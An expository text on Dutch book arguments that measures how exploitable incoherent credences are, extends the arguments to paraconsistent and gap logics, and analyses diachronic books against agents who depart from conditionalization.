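To measure how exploitable an agent is, we have to compare its sure loss with the size of the bets that produced it. A bookmaker can make the loss itself as large as it likes by trading more tickets. Trading the two rain tickets once costs the agent $0.20, and trading a hundred pairs costs it $20, with no change in its credences. *Measures of incoherence* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 2002) points out that the number of tickets reflects how much the other party wants to bet.

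The simplest way is to cap the total stake at $1, so that the bookmaker can trade one ticket in total, divided up however it likes. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, find the largest guaranteed profit under this cap with a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers can solve efficiently. Let pᵢ be the agent's price for claim i, and let bᵢ be the number of tickets on it that the bookmaker buys, with a negative number if it sells. Let wᵢ be 1 if the claim is true in a given outcome and 0 if it is false. The problem is then to choose the bᵢ so as to

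maximise t,

subject to b₁(w₁ − p₁) + … + bₙ(wₙ − pₙ) ≥ t in every possible outcome,

and |b₁| + … + |bₙ| ≤ 1.

The first constraint makes t a profit that the bookmaker is sure to get, and the second limits the total stake.

In the example, suppose the bookmaker buys x tickets on A and sells y tickets on "A and B", where x + y = 1. Its profit is 0.7x − 0.5y if both claims are true and 0.5y − 0.3x if both are false. It makes more than either amount if A is true and B is false, so that case can't be the worst. With half a ticket of each, it makes $0.10 in both other cases. If it buys 0.6 and sells 0.4, it makes $0.22 when both claims are true but only $0.02 when both are false. The even split gives the largest guaranteed profit, so the value of the program is 0.1.

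This number is also the smallest d such that the agent could become coherent without changing any price by more than d. Our agent can raise its price for A from 0.3 to 0.4 and lower its price for "A and B" from 0.5 to 0.4, a change of 0.1 in each. Two changes smaller than 0.1 would not be enough, because the price for "A and B" starts 0.2 above the price for A and must not exceed it.

One half of this duality follows from the converse theorem. Suppose some coherent list of prices differs from the agent's by at most d for each claim. At the coherent prices, the bookmaker's bets make no profit in at least one outcome. Making the same bets at the agent's prices adds at most d per dollar staked to the bookmaker's profit, so with a total stake of $1 the bookmaker can't guarantee itself more than d.

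For the other half, Andrews and Sarkar use the minimax theorem, a standard result about games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. In this game, the bookmaker chooses its bets, and an opponent chooses the probabilities of the outcomes to make the bookmaker's expected profit as small as possible. If the bookmaker moves first, the opponent can do no better than to make the bookmaker's worst outcome certain, so the bookmaker's best result is the value of the linear program. If the opponent moves first, the bookmaker puts its whole dollar on the claim whose probability differs most from the agent's price. Its expected profit equals that difference, so the opponent picks the probabilities that make the largest difference as small as possible. By the minimax theorem, the order of the moves doesn't affect the result, so the two values are the same.

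When prices violate additivity, the gap is shared among three prices instead of two. In a case from Andrews and Sarkar, the stated probabilities of two incompatible events were 0.4000 and 0.3833, and the stated probability of one or the other was 0.8167, which is 0.0334 too high. The bookmaker trades a third of a ticket at each of the three prices and makes a little over 1.1 cents. The forecaster could become coherent by changing each probability by about 0.011.

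The measure requires only the prices and the logical relations between the claims, so one can apply it before anyone knows the outcomes, which is part of its appeal for testing language models. Like the Bayesian standard, it does not measure accuracy, so a forecaster who was certain that every share price would rise by exactly 150% would get a perfect score of 0. Asking an agent for more prices can raise its score but never lower it, because the bookmaker can ignore any ticket.

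An exploiter can sometimes do better by leaving out a ticket. Schervish and colleagues give an example with three claims, exactly one of which is true, priced at 0.1, 0.8 and 0.7. Selling the agent one ticket on each makes $0.60 on a total stake of $3, a rate of 0.20. Selling only the last two makes at least $0.50 on a stake of $2, a rate of 0.25. The duality explains why adding the ticket priced at 0.1 doesn't help. To become coherent, the agent must cut 0.8 and 0.7 by about 0.25 each, and lowering 0.1 to 0 is a smaller change than that.

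The program may get very large as claims are added. Ten unrelated claims have 1,024 possible combinations of truth and falsehood, and each further unrelated claim doubles the number. De Bona and Finger (2014), in *Notes on measuring inconsistency in probabilistic logic*, note that if a list of prices is coherent, this can be shown by putting weights on at most one more outcome than there are prices. It is still difficult to find those outcomes.

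### Other ways to measure the loss

The size of a bet can be measured by its stake, but Schervish and colleagues also consider the most that each party could lose. They call these amounts escrows, since each is the deposit that would cover one party's worst result. An agent that buys a ticket for 30 cents can lose 30 cents, while the seller can lose 70 cents, and the two amounts add up to the $1 stake. (In their paper, the exploitable party is the bookie and the exploiter is the gambler.)

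When there are several bets, we can divide the sure loss by either the sum of their sizes or the largest size, which gives six measures. For the agent with credence 0.3 in A and 0.5 in "A and B", all six are highest when the bookmaker trades equal numbers of the two tickets.

| Size of a bet | Loss divided by the sum of the sizes | Loss divided by the largest size |
|---|---|---|
| The most the agent can lose on it | 0.2 / 1.2 ≈ 0.17 | 0.2 / 0.7 ≈ 0.29 |
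| The most the bookmaker can lose on it | 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25 | 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.40 |
| The stake | 0.2 / 2 = 0.10 | 0.2 / 1 = 0.20 |

The choice of measure matters because the measures don't all rank agents in the same order. The juror from the previous section, for example, has credence 0.3 in guilt and 0.4 in innocence, while a detective might be sure that exactly one of four suspects is guilty but have credence of only 1/8 in the guilt of each. A bookmaker can buy the juror's two tickets for $0.70, or the detective's four for $0.50, and collect $1 in either case.

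| The sure loss divided by | Juror | Detective | More incoherent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sum of what the agent can lose on each bet | 0.23 | 0.14 | Juror |
| The sum of what the bookmaker can lose on each bet | 0.43 | 1.00 | Detective |
| The total stake | 0.15 | 0.125 | Juror |
| The largest stake | 0.30 | 0.50 | Detective |

A bookmaker with only 50 cents would rather trade with the detective, because it could double its money. A bookmaker with plenty of money that could trade only one ticket in total would prefer the juror. Both preferences are reasonable, and neither shows whose beliefs are more inconsistent.

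The escrow measures are easy to interpret, but they give odd results when a single price guarantees a loss. An agent with credence 0.9 in a tautology will sell a $1 ticket on it for 90 cents and is certain to lose 10 cents. This is also the most it can lose, so the first measure gives a rate of 1. The rate is still 1 at credence 0.99, but falls to 0 at credence 1. The second measure is undefined because it divides by the most the bookmaker can lose, which is zero. Measuring by stakes gives more sensible rates of 0.10 for credence 0.9 and 0.01 for credence 0.99. Schervish and colleagues conclude that stakes may have better mathematical properties, though they found no practical interpretation for them like the one for escrows.

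They also apply their measures to a common habit in statistics. Suppose a researcher takes one noisy measurement to decide whether a quantity is 0 (the null hypothesis) or 1. However precise her instrument is, she always uses the best test that has a 5% chance of rejecting the null hypothesis when it is true. If the measurement error has a standard deviation of 1, switching to a 10% test would raise the risk of rejecting a true null hypothesis by 5 percentage points and lower the risk of missing a true alternative by about 13. If the two errors are equally bad, she should refuse to switch only if her credence in the null hypothesis is at least 0.72. If the standard deviation is 2, switching to a 1% test would lower the risk of rejecting a true null hypothesis by 4 points and raise the risk of missing a true alternative by about 9. She should refuse that switch only if her credence is at most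 0.70.

In effect, the researcher buys a ticket on the null hypothesis for about 72 cents and sells one for about 70 cents. She loses about 2.4 cents on the pair, a rate of 0.024 when divided by the sum of what she could lose on each ticket. The worst choice of alternative tests raises the rate to 0.083. Schervish and colleagues argue that preferring one test to another is a willingness to exchange one pattern of errors for another, and they treat these exchanges as the bets. This is their reply to a classical statistician who might object that she never assigned the hypothesis a probability or offered to bet on it.

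Nor can we choose a measure by listing every property we would like it to have. De Bona and Finger prove that three plausible properties conflict:

- The measure is zero for coherent prices and only for them.
- Small changes in the prices make only small changes in the measure.
- Removing a price makes no difference if the price isn't part of any minimal conflict, meaning a set of incoherent prices that would become coherent if we removed any one of them.

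Prices of 0.51 for "A and B" and 0.5 for "A but not B" conflict, since they add up to more than 1. A price of 0.8 for A is compatible with either of them separately, so it isn't part of any minimal conflict, and under the third property the measure should ignore it. As the 0.51 falls gradually to 0.5, the conflict between the first two prices shrinks to nothing, so the measure should shrink to zero. But prices of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8 are still incoherent, because A should have a price of 1. The linear program violates the third property, since its value is 0.07 for the original three prices and would be only 0.005 without the price of A. This seems the right property to give up, because 0.8 is badly wrong given the other two prices together.

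### Does becoming less incoherent reduce the loss?

Few people could make all their credences coherent, so it matters whether getting closer to coherence helps. *Updating Incoherent Credences* (De Bona and Staffel 2021) caps the stake on each ticket at $1 but doesn't cap the total. Under this rule, the largest sure loss equals the Manhattan distance from the agent's credences to the nearest coherent ones, which is the total size of the changes needed to reach them. For our agent this distance is 0.2, the loss in the first table. The agent could remove the loss by raising its credence in A to 0.5, lowering its credence in "A and B" to 0.3, or moving both to the same value in between.

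The distance and the largest sure loss are the same number, so reducing one reduces the other by the same amount. An agent can therefore reduce this loss without becoming fully coherent. If it moves halfway to (0.4, 0.4), to credences of 0.35 and 0.45, the most it can surely lose on $1 tickets falls from $0.20 to $0.10.

The result depends on matching the measure to the cap. Suppose someone has credence 0.6 in each of P, not-P, Q and not-Q, where P and Q are unrelated. With a $1 limit on each ticket, they can lose $0.40, or $0.20 on each pair. If they correct their credences in Q and not-Q so that they add up to 1, but raise those in P and not-P to 0.65, the possible loss falls to $0.30, so they have become less incoherent by De Bona and Staffel's measure. But with a $1 limit on the total stake, the possible loss rises from $0.10 to $0.15, because the bookmaker can put the whole dollar on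 P and not-P. Limiting each ticket seems fairer to someone who has corrected one of two mistakes, but here the other mistake has got worse, and it isn't obvious how much the correction should offset that.

De Bona and Staffel also describe how an incoherent agent can form new opinions without increasing its possible loss. Each new credence must fit at least one of the nearest coherent sets of credences. For our agent, all of those sets give A and "A and B" the same credence, somewhere from 0.3 to 0.5. The agent can therefore adopt any credence from 0.3 to 1 in B, but its credence in "A but not B" must be 0. Any higher credence x would raise the possible loss to 0.2 + x, as in the three-ticket book.

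*Approximate Coherentism and Luck* (2022) argues that Bayesian updating can leave an incoherent agent less coherent than before. Suppose an agent has credence 0.1 in E, 0.05 in "E and A", and 0.08 in "E but not A". The last two should add up to the first, but they exceed it by 0.03. If the agent learns E and applies the ratio formula, it divides both by 0.1 and ends up with credence 0.5 in A and 0.8 in not-A. These add up to 1.3, so on $1 bets an error of 3 cents has become one of 30 cents. De Bona and Staffel avoid this problem by using a different rule for incoherent agents, and they prove that such an agent can always find an updating plan that adds nothing to the loss it already faces.

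Even when the possible loss does fall, the agent may not make better decisions. Konek, in *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value*, discusses Joshua, who knows that a coin has a 0.2 chance of landing heads but has credence 0.2 in heads and 0.2 in tails. A bookmaker can buy both tickets from him for $0.40 and collect $1. Moving both credences towards 0.5 steadily reduces this loss, and by some measures makes his credences more accurate however the coin lands. But suppose Joshua has to choose between these two options:

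| | Heads | Tails | Average, given the known chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| First option | 3 | 4 | 3.8 |
| Second option | −1 | 6 | 4.6 |

If he relies on his credence of 0.2 in heads, he chooses the second option, which is better. Once that credence rises above 1/3, he chooses the first. (If he relied on his credence in tails, he would choose the first option before and after the change.) So the change makes him less exploitable but leads him to choose the worse option in this decision.

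Joshua could also have removed the loss by keeping his credence in heads and raising his credence in tails to 0.8. The total change is 0.6 either way, so the two corrections are equal on De Bona and Staffel's measure, and only his knowledge of the coin gives him a reason to prefer one. They allow for such cases. An agent that doesn't know the source of its incoherence has reason to make the smallest change that removes the loss, but one that discovers a particular error should correct that error, even if a smaller change would remove the loss. For example, if the agent with the rain tickets realises that it reached 0.5 by thinking only about the wind, it should reconsider its credence in "A and B" and leave its credence in rain alone.

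## Logics in which a claim can be both true and false

In the book against P and not-P, the bookmaker relies on exactly one of the two tickets paying out. Some philosophers think this assumption fails for certain claims. A standard example is the liar sentence, L, which reads "this sentence is not true". Williams, in *Rational Illogicality*, sets out a short argument that leads from L to a contradiction:

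1. L or not-L.
2. If L, then L and not-L. (If L is true, then things are as it describes, so it is not true.)
3. If not-L, then L and not-L. (If L is not true, then that is just what it describes, so it is true.)
4. Therefore, L and not-L.

Many philosophers look for a mistake in the liar argument, but Graham Priest accepts its conclusion. Someone who agrees with him will presumably have a high credence in L, in not-L and in "L and not-L". The classical axioms require a credence of 0 in "L and not-L". They also forbid anyone to be more confident in a contradiction than in any other claim, because in classical logic everything follows from a contradiction. Williams (2013) points out in *Probability and nonclassical logic* that a person who found the liar argument convincing would therefore have to be at least as confident that the moon is made of green cheese as in "L and not-L".

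Agents who follow Priest's logic violate the classical probability axioms. Whether they are exploitable depends on what a bet on a claim pays when the claim is both true and false.

### A logic with three values

Priest's "logic of paradox" gives each claim one of three values: true only, both true and false, or false only. Negation swaps "true only" with "false only" and leaves "both" unchanged. If we rank the values from "true only" at the top to "false only" at the bottom, "A and B" takes the lower of A's and B's values, and "A or B" takes the higher.

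| P | not-P | P and not-P | P or not-P |
|---|---|---|---|
| True only | False only | False only | True only |
| Both | Both | Both | Both |
| False only | True only | False only | True only |

A claim is at least true if its value is "true only" or "both". An argument is valid in this logic if its conclusion is at least true whenever all its premises are. "P or not-P" is always at least true, so it remains a logical truth.

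In these logics, however, a contradiction does not entail every claim. The classical proof that it does goes from P to "P or the moon is made of green cheese", and then uses not-P to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese. The last step is invalid here. If P is both true and false and the claim about the moon is only false, then both premises of that step are true as well as false, but its conclusion is only false.

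### What the tickets pay

Suppose an agent has credence 0.8 in P and 0.7 in not-P, and a bookmaker sells it a bet on each for a total of $1.50. If P is only true or only false, one bet pays $1 and the agent loses $0.50. If P is both true and false, the result depends on the rule for settling bets.

| Rule for "both" | P true only | P both | P false only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each ticket pays $1 | −$0.50 | +$0.50 | −$0.50 |
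| Each ticket pays $0.50 | −$0.50 | −$0.50 | −$0.50 |
| Neither ticket pays | −$0.50 | −$1.50 | −$0.50 |
| A classical referee picks one ticket to pay | −$0.50 | −$0.50 | −$0.50 |
| The bookmaker refunds both tickets | −$0.50 | $0 | −$0.50 |

Under the first rule, the agent may profit. No other combination of the two tickets can guarantee it a loss either. As in the converse theorem, the agent is safe because its credences are a weighted average of the permitted outcomes. The weights are 0.3 for "true only", 0.5 for "both" and 0.2 for "false only". P is at least true in the first two cases, so the credence in P is 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8. Not-P is at least true in the last two, so the credence in not-P is 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7.

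Under this rule, the juror with credence 0.3 in guilt and 0.4 in innocence is still exploitable, since a bookmaker can buy both tickets for $0.70 and collect at least $1. To avoid exploitation, the two credences must add up to 1 or more. If instead neither ticket pays when P is both true and false, the credences must add up to 1 or less. If each ticket pays half, or a referee picks one to pay, they must add up to exactly 1, as in the classical case.

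Refunding tickets on claims that are both true and false makes the test almost useless. If P is both, so is every claim built from P with "and", "or" and "not". The bookmaker must then refund every ticket on these claims, and the agent breaks even. These tickets therefore can't produce a sure loss at any price. But an agent that buys the tickets at 80 and 70 cents still can't gain from them.

### The theorems of Paris and Williams

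In *A note on the Dutch Book method*, Paris (2001) gave a proof of the Dutch book theorem that also applies to modal, intuitionistic and paraconsistent logics. (A logic is paraconsistent if a contradiction in it doesn't entail every claim.) To apply the theorem to a new logic, we list the outcomes that the logic permits and write down what each ticket pays in each outcome. An agent's prices are safe from a Dutch book exactly when they are a weighted average of those lists of payouts. Williams (2012) extended the result to logics in which a ticket can pay a fraction of a dollar.

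The reason is that the geometric proof for classical prices never uses the fact that a ticket on not-P pays when a ticket on P doesn't.

Paris also found axioms for these new probabilities. Gil Sanchez, Gyenis and Wroński (2022), in *Nonclassical Probability, Convex Hulls, and Dutch Books*, restate them as three conditions:

- Logical truths have probability 1, and claims that entail everything have probability 0.
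- If A entails B, then B is at least as probable as A.
- P(A or B) + P(A and B) = P(A) + P(B).

Prices are safe exactly when they satisfy the axioms, if three conditions hold. First, every ticket pays $1 or nothing. Second, a ticket on "A and B" pays exactly when the tickets on A and on B both pay, and a ticket on "A or B" pays exactly when at least one of them does. Third, A entails B exactly when a ticket on B pays whenever a ticket on A does. Priest's logic meets these conditions under the first settlement rule. When the logic is classical, the axioms reduce to the classical ones.

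If tickets can pay half, the axioms have to change. Gil Sanchez and colleagues found a set of four for this case. One requires the credences in a claim and its negation to add up to 1, which is why an agent with credences of 0.8 and 0.7 loses money under this payout rule.

### Claims that are neither true nor false

The same method works for logics with gaps, in which a claim can be neither true nor false. Williams's example is Patchy, a colour swatch on the borderline between red and orange. Suppose "Patchy is red" and "Patchy is not red" are both gaps, and tickets on gaps pay nothing. An agent can then have credences of 0.3 and 0.4 in them without being exploitable, because a bookmaker who buys both tickets for $0.70 may never collect anything.

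If Patchy is a borderline case of red, then on some accounts of vagueness "Patchy is red or Patchy is not red" is true even though neither half is. An agent could then have credence 1 in the whole claim and 0 in each half. These credences violate the additivity axiom, but they match what the tickets pay, so no Dutch book is possible.

Weatherson (2001), in *From Classical to Intuitionistic Probability*, reaches a similar result by considering when bets pay out. On his account, a ticket on P pays only when it becomes known that P. Suppose an agent considers two tickets, one that a suspect committed a murder and one that the suspect did not, and the case may never be solved. The agent could reasonably offer less than 50 cents for each, even if the winning ticket would also pay interest for the delay, because both might turn out worthless.

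Weatherson represents the agent's credences with probabilities based on intuitionistic logic, in which "P or not-P" is not a logical truth. A ticket on "A or B" wins only once a ticket on A or a ticket on B has won. He proves that an agent's credences obey these probability laws exactly when it values sets of tickets consistently, meaning that it never values one set above another that is guaranteed to pay at least as much. The laws still rule out credences of 0.8 in P and 0.7 in not-P. Nobody can come to know both, so the agent's two tickets will never pay more than $1 between them.

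A classical logician can agree with Weatherson about the prices. The tickets he describes are in effect bets on "someone will find out that P" and "someone will find out that not-P". These claims can't both be true but can both be false, so classical credences in them may add up to less than 1. The low prices are therefore no evidence against classical logic unless one thinks, as some of the philosophers Weatherson is addressing do, that for a claim to be true is just for us to be in a position to assert it.

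### Does a bet need a definite settlement?

Money either changes hands or doesn't, but a bet can still have a definite result when P is both true and false, because "pay both tickets" is a definite instruction. It conflicts only with the further demand that exactly one of the two tickets pay, which a believer in true contradictions has no reason to accept. Gilbert Harman made a similar point about intuitionistic logic. According to Weatherson, Harman argued that using a Dutch book to condemn two low prices begs the question, because the argument depends on "P or not-P" being a logical truth.

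A more practical worry is that a referee has to decide when the rule applies. The referee can't determine by observation whether the liar sentence is both true and false, so they would have to decide whether Priest is right before paying anyone.

Bets are easier to settle if "both" describes what people report. Childers, Majer and Milne (2021), in *The (Relevant) Logic of Scientific Discovery*, apply a four-valued logic to laboratories, which can report a result, its negation, both or neither. A laboratory might report both because its equipment is faulty. They invite nervous readers to replace "true" with "reported true". *Two-layered logics for paraconsistent probabilities* (2023) similarly uses "both" for a claim that a source describes as true and also as false. A referee can settle tickets on such reports by reading them, and even a classical logician would then find credences of 0.8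 and 0.7 unremarkable. The absence of a Dutch book is therefore little evidence that any contradictions are true.

Suppose the laboratory can report P, not-P, both, or neither, and a ticket on a claim pays whenever the laboratory reports that claim. Then the agent can have any credences from 0 to 1 in P and not-P without that pair making it exploitable. It would still have to avoid other mistakes, such as being more confident in "rain and wind" than in rain.

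A classical referee doesn't necessarily make Priest's followers exploitable either. The agent in the table loses under the referee's rule because it still uses its credences as prices. Gil Sanchez and colleagues object to this way of setting prices. The usual argument for it is that buying the ticket then has an expected value of zero, but that calculation assumes only two results. When there are three, a single credence in P doesn't determine how much of it belongs to "true only" and how much to "both".

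One proposal is to price a ticket on a claim by assigning a separate credence to each truth value the claim could have, multiplying each credence by what the ticket would pay in that case, and adding the results. For the agent with credences of 0.3 in "true only", 0.5 in "both" and 0.2 in "false only", the price depends on the rule for what the ticket pays.

| Rule for "both" | Price of the P ticket | Price of the not-P ticket |
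|---|---|---|
| Each ticket pays $1 | $0.80 | $0.70 |
| Each ticket pays $0.50 | $0.55 | $0.45 |
| Neither ticket pays | $0.30 | $0.20 |

Both tickets are fairly priced in every row, and the agent is not exploitable under any of the three rules. If a referee tossed a coin to choose which ticket to pay, the prices would again be 55 and 45 cents. The agent's opinion of P is the same throughout, so the earlier loss of $0.50 came from pricing the tickets for one rule and settling them under another. An agent that knows how the bookmaker will settle the tickets can avoid this loss.

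Williams raises a related problem by asking how confident someone who knew everything would be in a half-true claim, and what a ticket on that claim should pay. If the person's credence would be one half but the ticket should pay nothing, an agent can have the ideal credence and be exploitable for having it. The conflict disappears if the two numbers are equal, but Williams leaves open whether they must be and, if so, why. Until someone answers that, we can't use Dutch books to choose between logics, because defenders of each logic can adopt a rule for settling bets under which their own credences don't make them exploitable.

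Gil Sanchez and colleagues also doubt that "both" should count as fully true for this purpose. They suggest that someone who knew P was both true and false might have credence 1 that P is true and credence 1 that P is false, which a single number can't express.

### Telling a believer from someone who is confused

Claiming to accept Priest's logic is not enough to protect an agent with conflicting credences from a bookmaker, because the logic also constrains credences. "P or not-P" has probability 1, so by the third axiom an agent with credence 0.8 in P and 0.7 in not-P must have credence 0.8 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.5 in "P and not-P".

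Someone who is merely confused would probably find "P and not-P" absurd and give it a credence of 0. A bookmaker can then sell them the tickets on P and not-P for $1.50 and get a ticket on "P and not-P" from them for free. If P is only true or only false, the person collects $1. If P is both, they collect $2 but owe $1 on the third ticket. They lose $0.50 in every case, even under the rule that favours them most. A believer would charge $0.50 for the third ticket and so avoid the sure loss.

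The agent with credences of 0.51 in rain and 0.51 in no rain would likewise need a credence of 0.02 that it will both rain and not rain. Few people would accept that about the weather, even among those who accept the liar argument. Williams shows that an agent can allow for non-classical outcomes and still be bound by the classical axioms wherever it has ruled those outcomes out. A follower of Priest who thinks that claims about rain are never both true and false should therefore have credences in rain and no rain that add up to 1.

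Changing the logic also doesn't help the fragmented agent that prices P differently at work and at home. The ticket it sells and the ticket it buys are identical, so it still loses under every rule in the first settlement table except refunds, which would cancel the trades.

Believers also respond differently to evidence. The ratio formula still holds in Priest's logic when tickets pay in full, so an agent with the credences above who learns that P is at least true should adopt a credence of 0.5 / 0.8, or 0.625, in not-P. This is lower than before, but a classical agent would reduce it to 0.

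A person may also be unsure which logic is correct. Williams imagines someone whose credence is split evenly between two logics. A certain claim is true in every outcome the first logic permits and false in every outcome the second permits. A credence of 0.5 in the claim seems reasonable, yet the first logic would require 1 and the second 0. Williams suggests listing every outcome the agent takes seriously, under either logic, and requiring its credences to be a weighted average of the truth values in those outcomes. This protects the agent from a sure loss across the whole list, but a longer list rules out fewer credences. *Belief Revision, Probabilism, and Logic Choice* (Mares 2014) applies a probability theory that fits many logics to the choice between them, so that an agent could have credences about which logic to choose.

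## How a bookmaker exploits a planned departure from Bayes' rule

A bookmaker couldn't plan to exploit Mahtani's cricket bettor, because the bookmaker couldn't know in the morning which way the bettor's credence would move. But an agent with an updating plan has fixed in advance which credences it will adopt after each thing it might learn, so a bookmaker who knows the plan can prepare bets for every case.

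David Lewis wrote these bets down in 1972 as a course handout. Teller (1973) published them in *Conditionalization and observation*. Lewis (1999) published the handout itself in *Why conditionalize?*, explaining that he had thought the argument was well known but couldn't find it anywhere.

### Four bets on an oil survey

Suppose a geologist is waiting for the results of a survey. Her credence that the survey will be positive is 0.5. Her credence that the field contains oil is 0.6 given a positive survey and 0.1 given a negative one, so her credence in "oil and a positive survey" is 0.3, and her overall credence in oil is 0.35. If she conditionalizes, she will raise her credence in oil to 0.6 after a positive result. But she is wary of surveys and plans to raise it to no more than 0.4.

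Before the results arrive, a bookmaker sells her three bets at her own prices.

| Bet | What it pays | Price |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 if the survey is positive and there is oil | $0.30 |
| 2 | $0.60 if the survey is negative | $0.30 |
| 3 | $0.20 if the survey is positive | $0.10 |

If the survey is negative, the bookmaker makes no more trades. If it is positive, the bookmaker buys a fourth bet from her for $0.40, her new price for a ticket that pays $1 if there is oil.

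| | Negative survey | Positive survey, oil | Positive survey, no oil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of bets 1 to 3 | −$0.70 | −$0.70 | −$0.70 |
| Payout on bet 1 | $0 | +$1.00 | $0 |
| Payout on bet 2 | +$0.60 | $0 | $0 |
| Payout on bet 3 | $0 | +$0.20 | +$0.20 |
| Price she gets for bet 4 | $0 | +$0.40 | +$0.40 |
| What she owes on bet 4 | $0 | −$1.00 | $0 |
| Total | −$0.10 | −$0.10 | −$0.10 |

Bets 1 and 2 together make a conditional bet. The geologist pays 60 cents for them and gets her money back if the survey is negative. If it is positive, she in effect holds an oil ticket, which the bookmaker buys back for 40 cents. With only these trades, she would break even after a negative survey and lose 20 cents after a positive one. Lewis's version stops there, because he thought risking a loss with no chance of gain was bad enough. Bet 3 spreads the loss over both results, so she loses 10 cents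 either way.

Each bet is exactly fair by her credences when she makes it, so she might decline it. Skyrms (1993), in *A Mistake in Dynamic Coherence Arguments?*, points out that the bookmaker can make every trade attractive to her and still profit. If the bookmaker added two cents in her favor to each of the four trades, the geologist would consider each one a bargain and still lose at least two cents overall.

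To find the general loss, let p be the agent's credence in E, c its credence in A given E, and q the lower credence in A that it plans to adopt on learning E. The first two bets cost c in total. Bet 3 pays c − q if E is true, so it costs (c − q)p. If E is false, the agent gets c back from bet 2. If E is true, it gets c − q from bet 3 and q for the ticket it sells, which is also c. In both cases the agent has lost the price of bet 3:

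loss = (c − q) × p.

The loss is the gap between the conditional credence and the planned credence, multiplied by the credence in E, so a bad plan costs little when the agent considers E unlikely. If the geologist's credence in a positive survey had been only 0.01, the same gap of 0.2 would have cost her a fifth of a cent per ticket.

The bookmaker needs only to know the geologist's credences and plan, and to see the survey result when she does. Lewis uses this to explain why an agent should conditionalize on all of her new evidence and nothing more. Suppose the full survey report describes the result as strongly positive, but the geologist hears only that it was positive. A bookmaker that had read the report might well profit from her, but this would show only that it knew more than she did. If she hears the full result too, her plan needs separate entries for strong and weak positives,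 and the bookmaker can test each one.

The bookmaker's strategy assumes that the agent has a plan for updating her beliefs and will follow it. It also assumes that no two of the things she might learn could both be true, as Gallow stresses in *Diachronic Dutch Books & Evidential Import*.

### Agents that overreact

If the planned credence is higher than the conditional one, the bookmaker buys first and sells later. For example, the night before, the agent with the late train has credence 0.2 in snow and 0.5 in a late train given snow, but plans to raise the second to 0.6 if it sees snow. The bookmaker pays the agent 10 cents for a ticket on "snow and a late train" and 40 cents for a bet that pays 50 cents if there is no snow. It also sells the agent, for 2 cents, a bet that pays 10 cents if there is snow.

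The agent now has 48 cents. If there is no snow, it owes 50 cents and has lost 2. If there is snow, it collects 10 cents and then pays 60 for a ticket that pays out if the train is late. Whatever that ticket pays, the agent owes on the ticket it sold the night before, so it has again lost 2 cents. The small bet on snow is the only trade that keeps the same direction whether an agent reacts too much or too little. In both cases the main bets lose money only when E is true, so the bookmaker needs the small bet to shift some of the loss to the case where E is false.

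Some people might overreact on principle. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen considered an agent that gives extra credence to whichever hypothesis best explains its evidence. To see what such a rule can cost, suppose a bag holds four fair coins and one double-headed coin. The agent will draw a coin at random and toss it twice. A double-headed coin is certain to land heads both times, and a fair coin has a 1/4 chance of doing so. The agent's credence that both tosses will land heads is therefore

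0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.4,

and its credence that the coin is double-headed, given two heads, is 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5. But a double-headed coin would explain two heads better than a fair one, so the agent plans to add a bonus of 0.1 and move to 0.6.

| | At least one tail | Both heads |
|---|---|---|
| Sells a ticket on "the coin is double-headed" | +$0.20 | +$0.20 |
| Sells a bet that pays $0.50 unless both tosses land heads | +$0.30 | +$0.30 |
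| Buys a bet that pays $0.10 if both tosses land heads | −$0.04 | −$0.04 |
| Settles the last two bets | −$0.50 | +$0.10 |
| Buys a ticket on "the coin is double-headed" | no trade | −$0.60 |
| Total | −$0.04 | −$0.04 |

After a tail, the coin can't be double-headed, so the agent owes nothing on the ticket it sold. After two heads, the ticket it buys cancels the ticket it sold.

The bonus counts explanatory success twice, because Bayes' rule already accounts for it. Two heads are four times as likely with a double-headed coin as with a fair one, so updating by Bayes' rule raises the odds that the coin is double-headed from 1:4 to even before the agent adds the bonus.

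Someone who thinks that good explanations are more likely to be true could avoid the loss by giving them higher credences from the start. An agent that began with credence 3/11 in the double-headed coin would reach 0.6 by conditionalization alone. That would be foolish here, because exactly one coin in five is double-headed. Scientific theories don't come in known proportions, so there is more room to let explanatory merit affect starting credences. The betting argument therefore counts against adding a planned bonus to conditionalization, not against inference to the best explanation in general. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, van Fraassen himself observed that a bookmaker can't guarantee a profit from an agent that hasn't committed itself in advance to a particular departure from conditionalization.

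### Today's credence and the average of tomorrow's

As in the late train example, if an agent plans to conditionalize, its credence today equals the weighted average of the credences it might have tomorrow. The geologist plans to have credence 0.1 in oil after a negative survey, as conditionalization requires, but 0.4 after a positive one. The weighted average is 0.25, which doesn't match her credence today of 0.35.

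A bookmaker can exploit this gap directly, without any bets on "oil and a positive survey":

1. Before the survey, the bookmaker sells her an oil ticket for $0.35.
2. It also pays her $0.25 for a promise to hand over, after the survey, whatever her price for an oil ticket is by then.
3. After the survey, it buys an oil ticket from her at that price.

The money she gets in the third step equals what she promised to hand over, and the two oil tickets cancel. She has lost 10 cents, the difference between $0.35 and $0.25.

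Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models*, ask how much a bookmaker can take in this way from an agent with limited wealth. Their agent must always have enough money to cover the most it might owe on everything it has sold, without counting anything it might win. Let D be the largest difference, for any event involving the quantity the agent is predicting, between its probability today and the average of its probabilities after the update. (Statisticians call this the total variation distance.) The most that the agent can surely lose is then a share

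D / (1 + D)

of its wealth.

For the geologist, D is 0.1, so the share is 1/11, or about 9%. Suppose she has $1 and the bookmaker repeats the three steps with s tickets. She then has 1 − 0.1s dollars left and must be able to pay s dollars if there is oil, so s can be at most 1/1.1, or about 0.91. Her loss is therefore at most about 9.1 cents.

Reason and colleagues prove that no other choice of bets on oil does better. The agent considers every trade fair when it makes it, so a sure loss L can come only from the difference between today's probabilities and the average of tomorrow's. L is therefore at most D times the spread between the best and worst payoffs of the bets the agent made on oil before the survey. Because the agent must be able to cover its debts, that spread is at most 1 − L. This gives L ≤ D(1 − L), which rearranges to the formula above. Since D can't exceed 1, a bookmaker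 can never take more than half of the agent's wealth in this way.

The result covers bets on oil before and after the survey, and bets on the survey before it happens. It doesn't cover bets on combinations of oil and survey outcomes, and an agent can satisfy the average requirement and still be exploitable through those bets.

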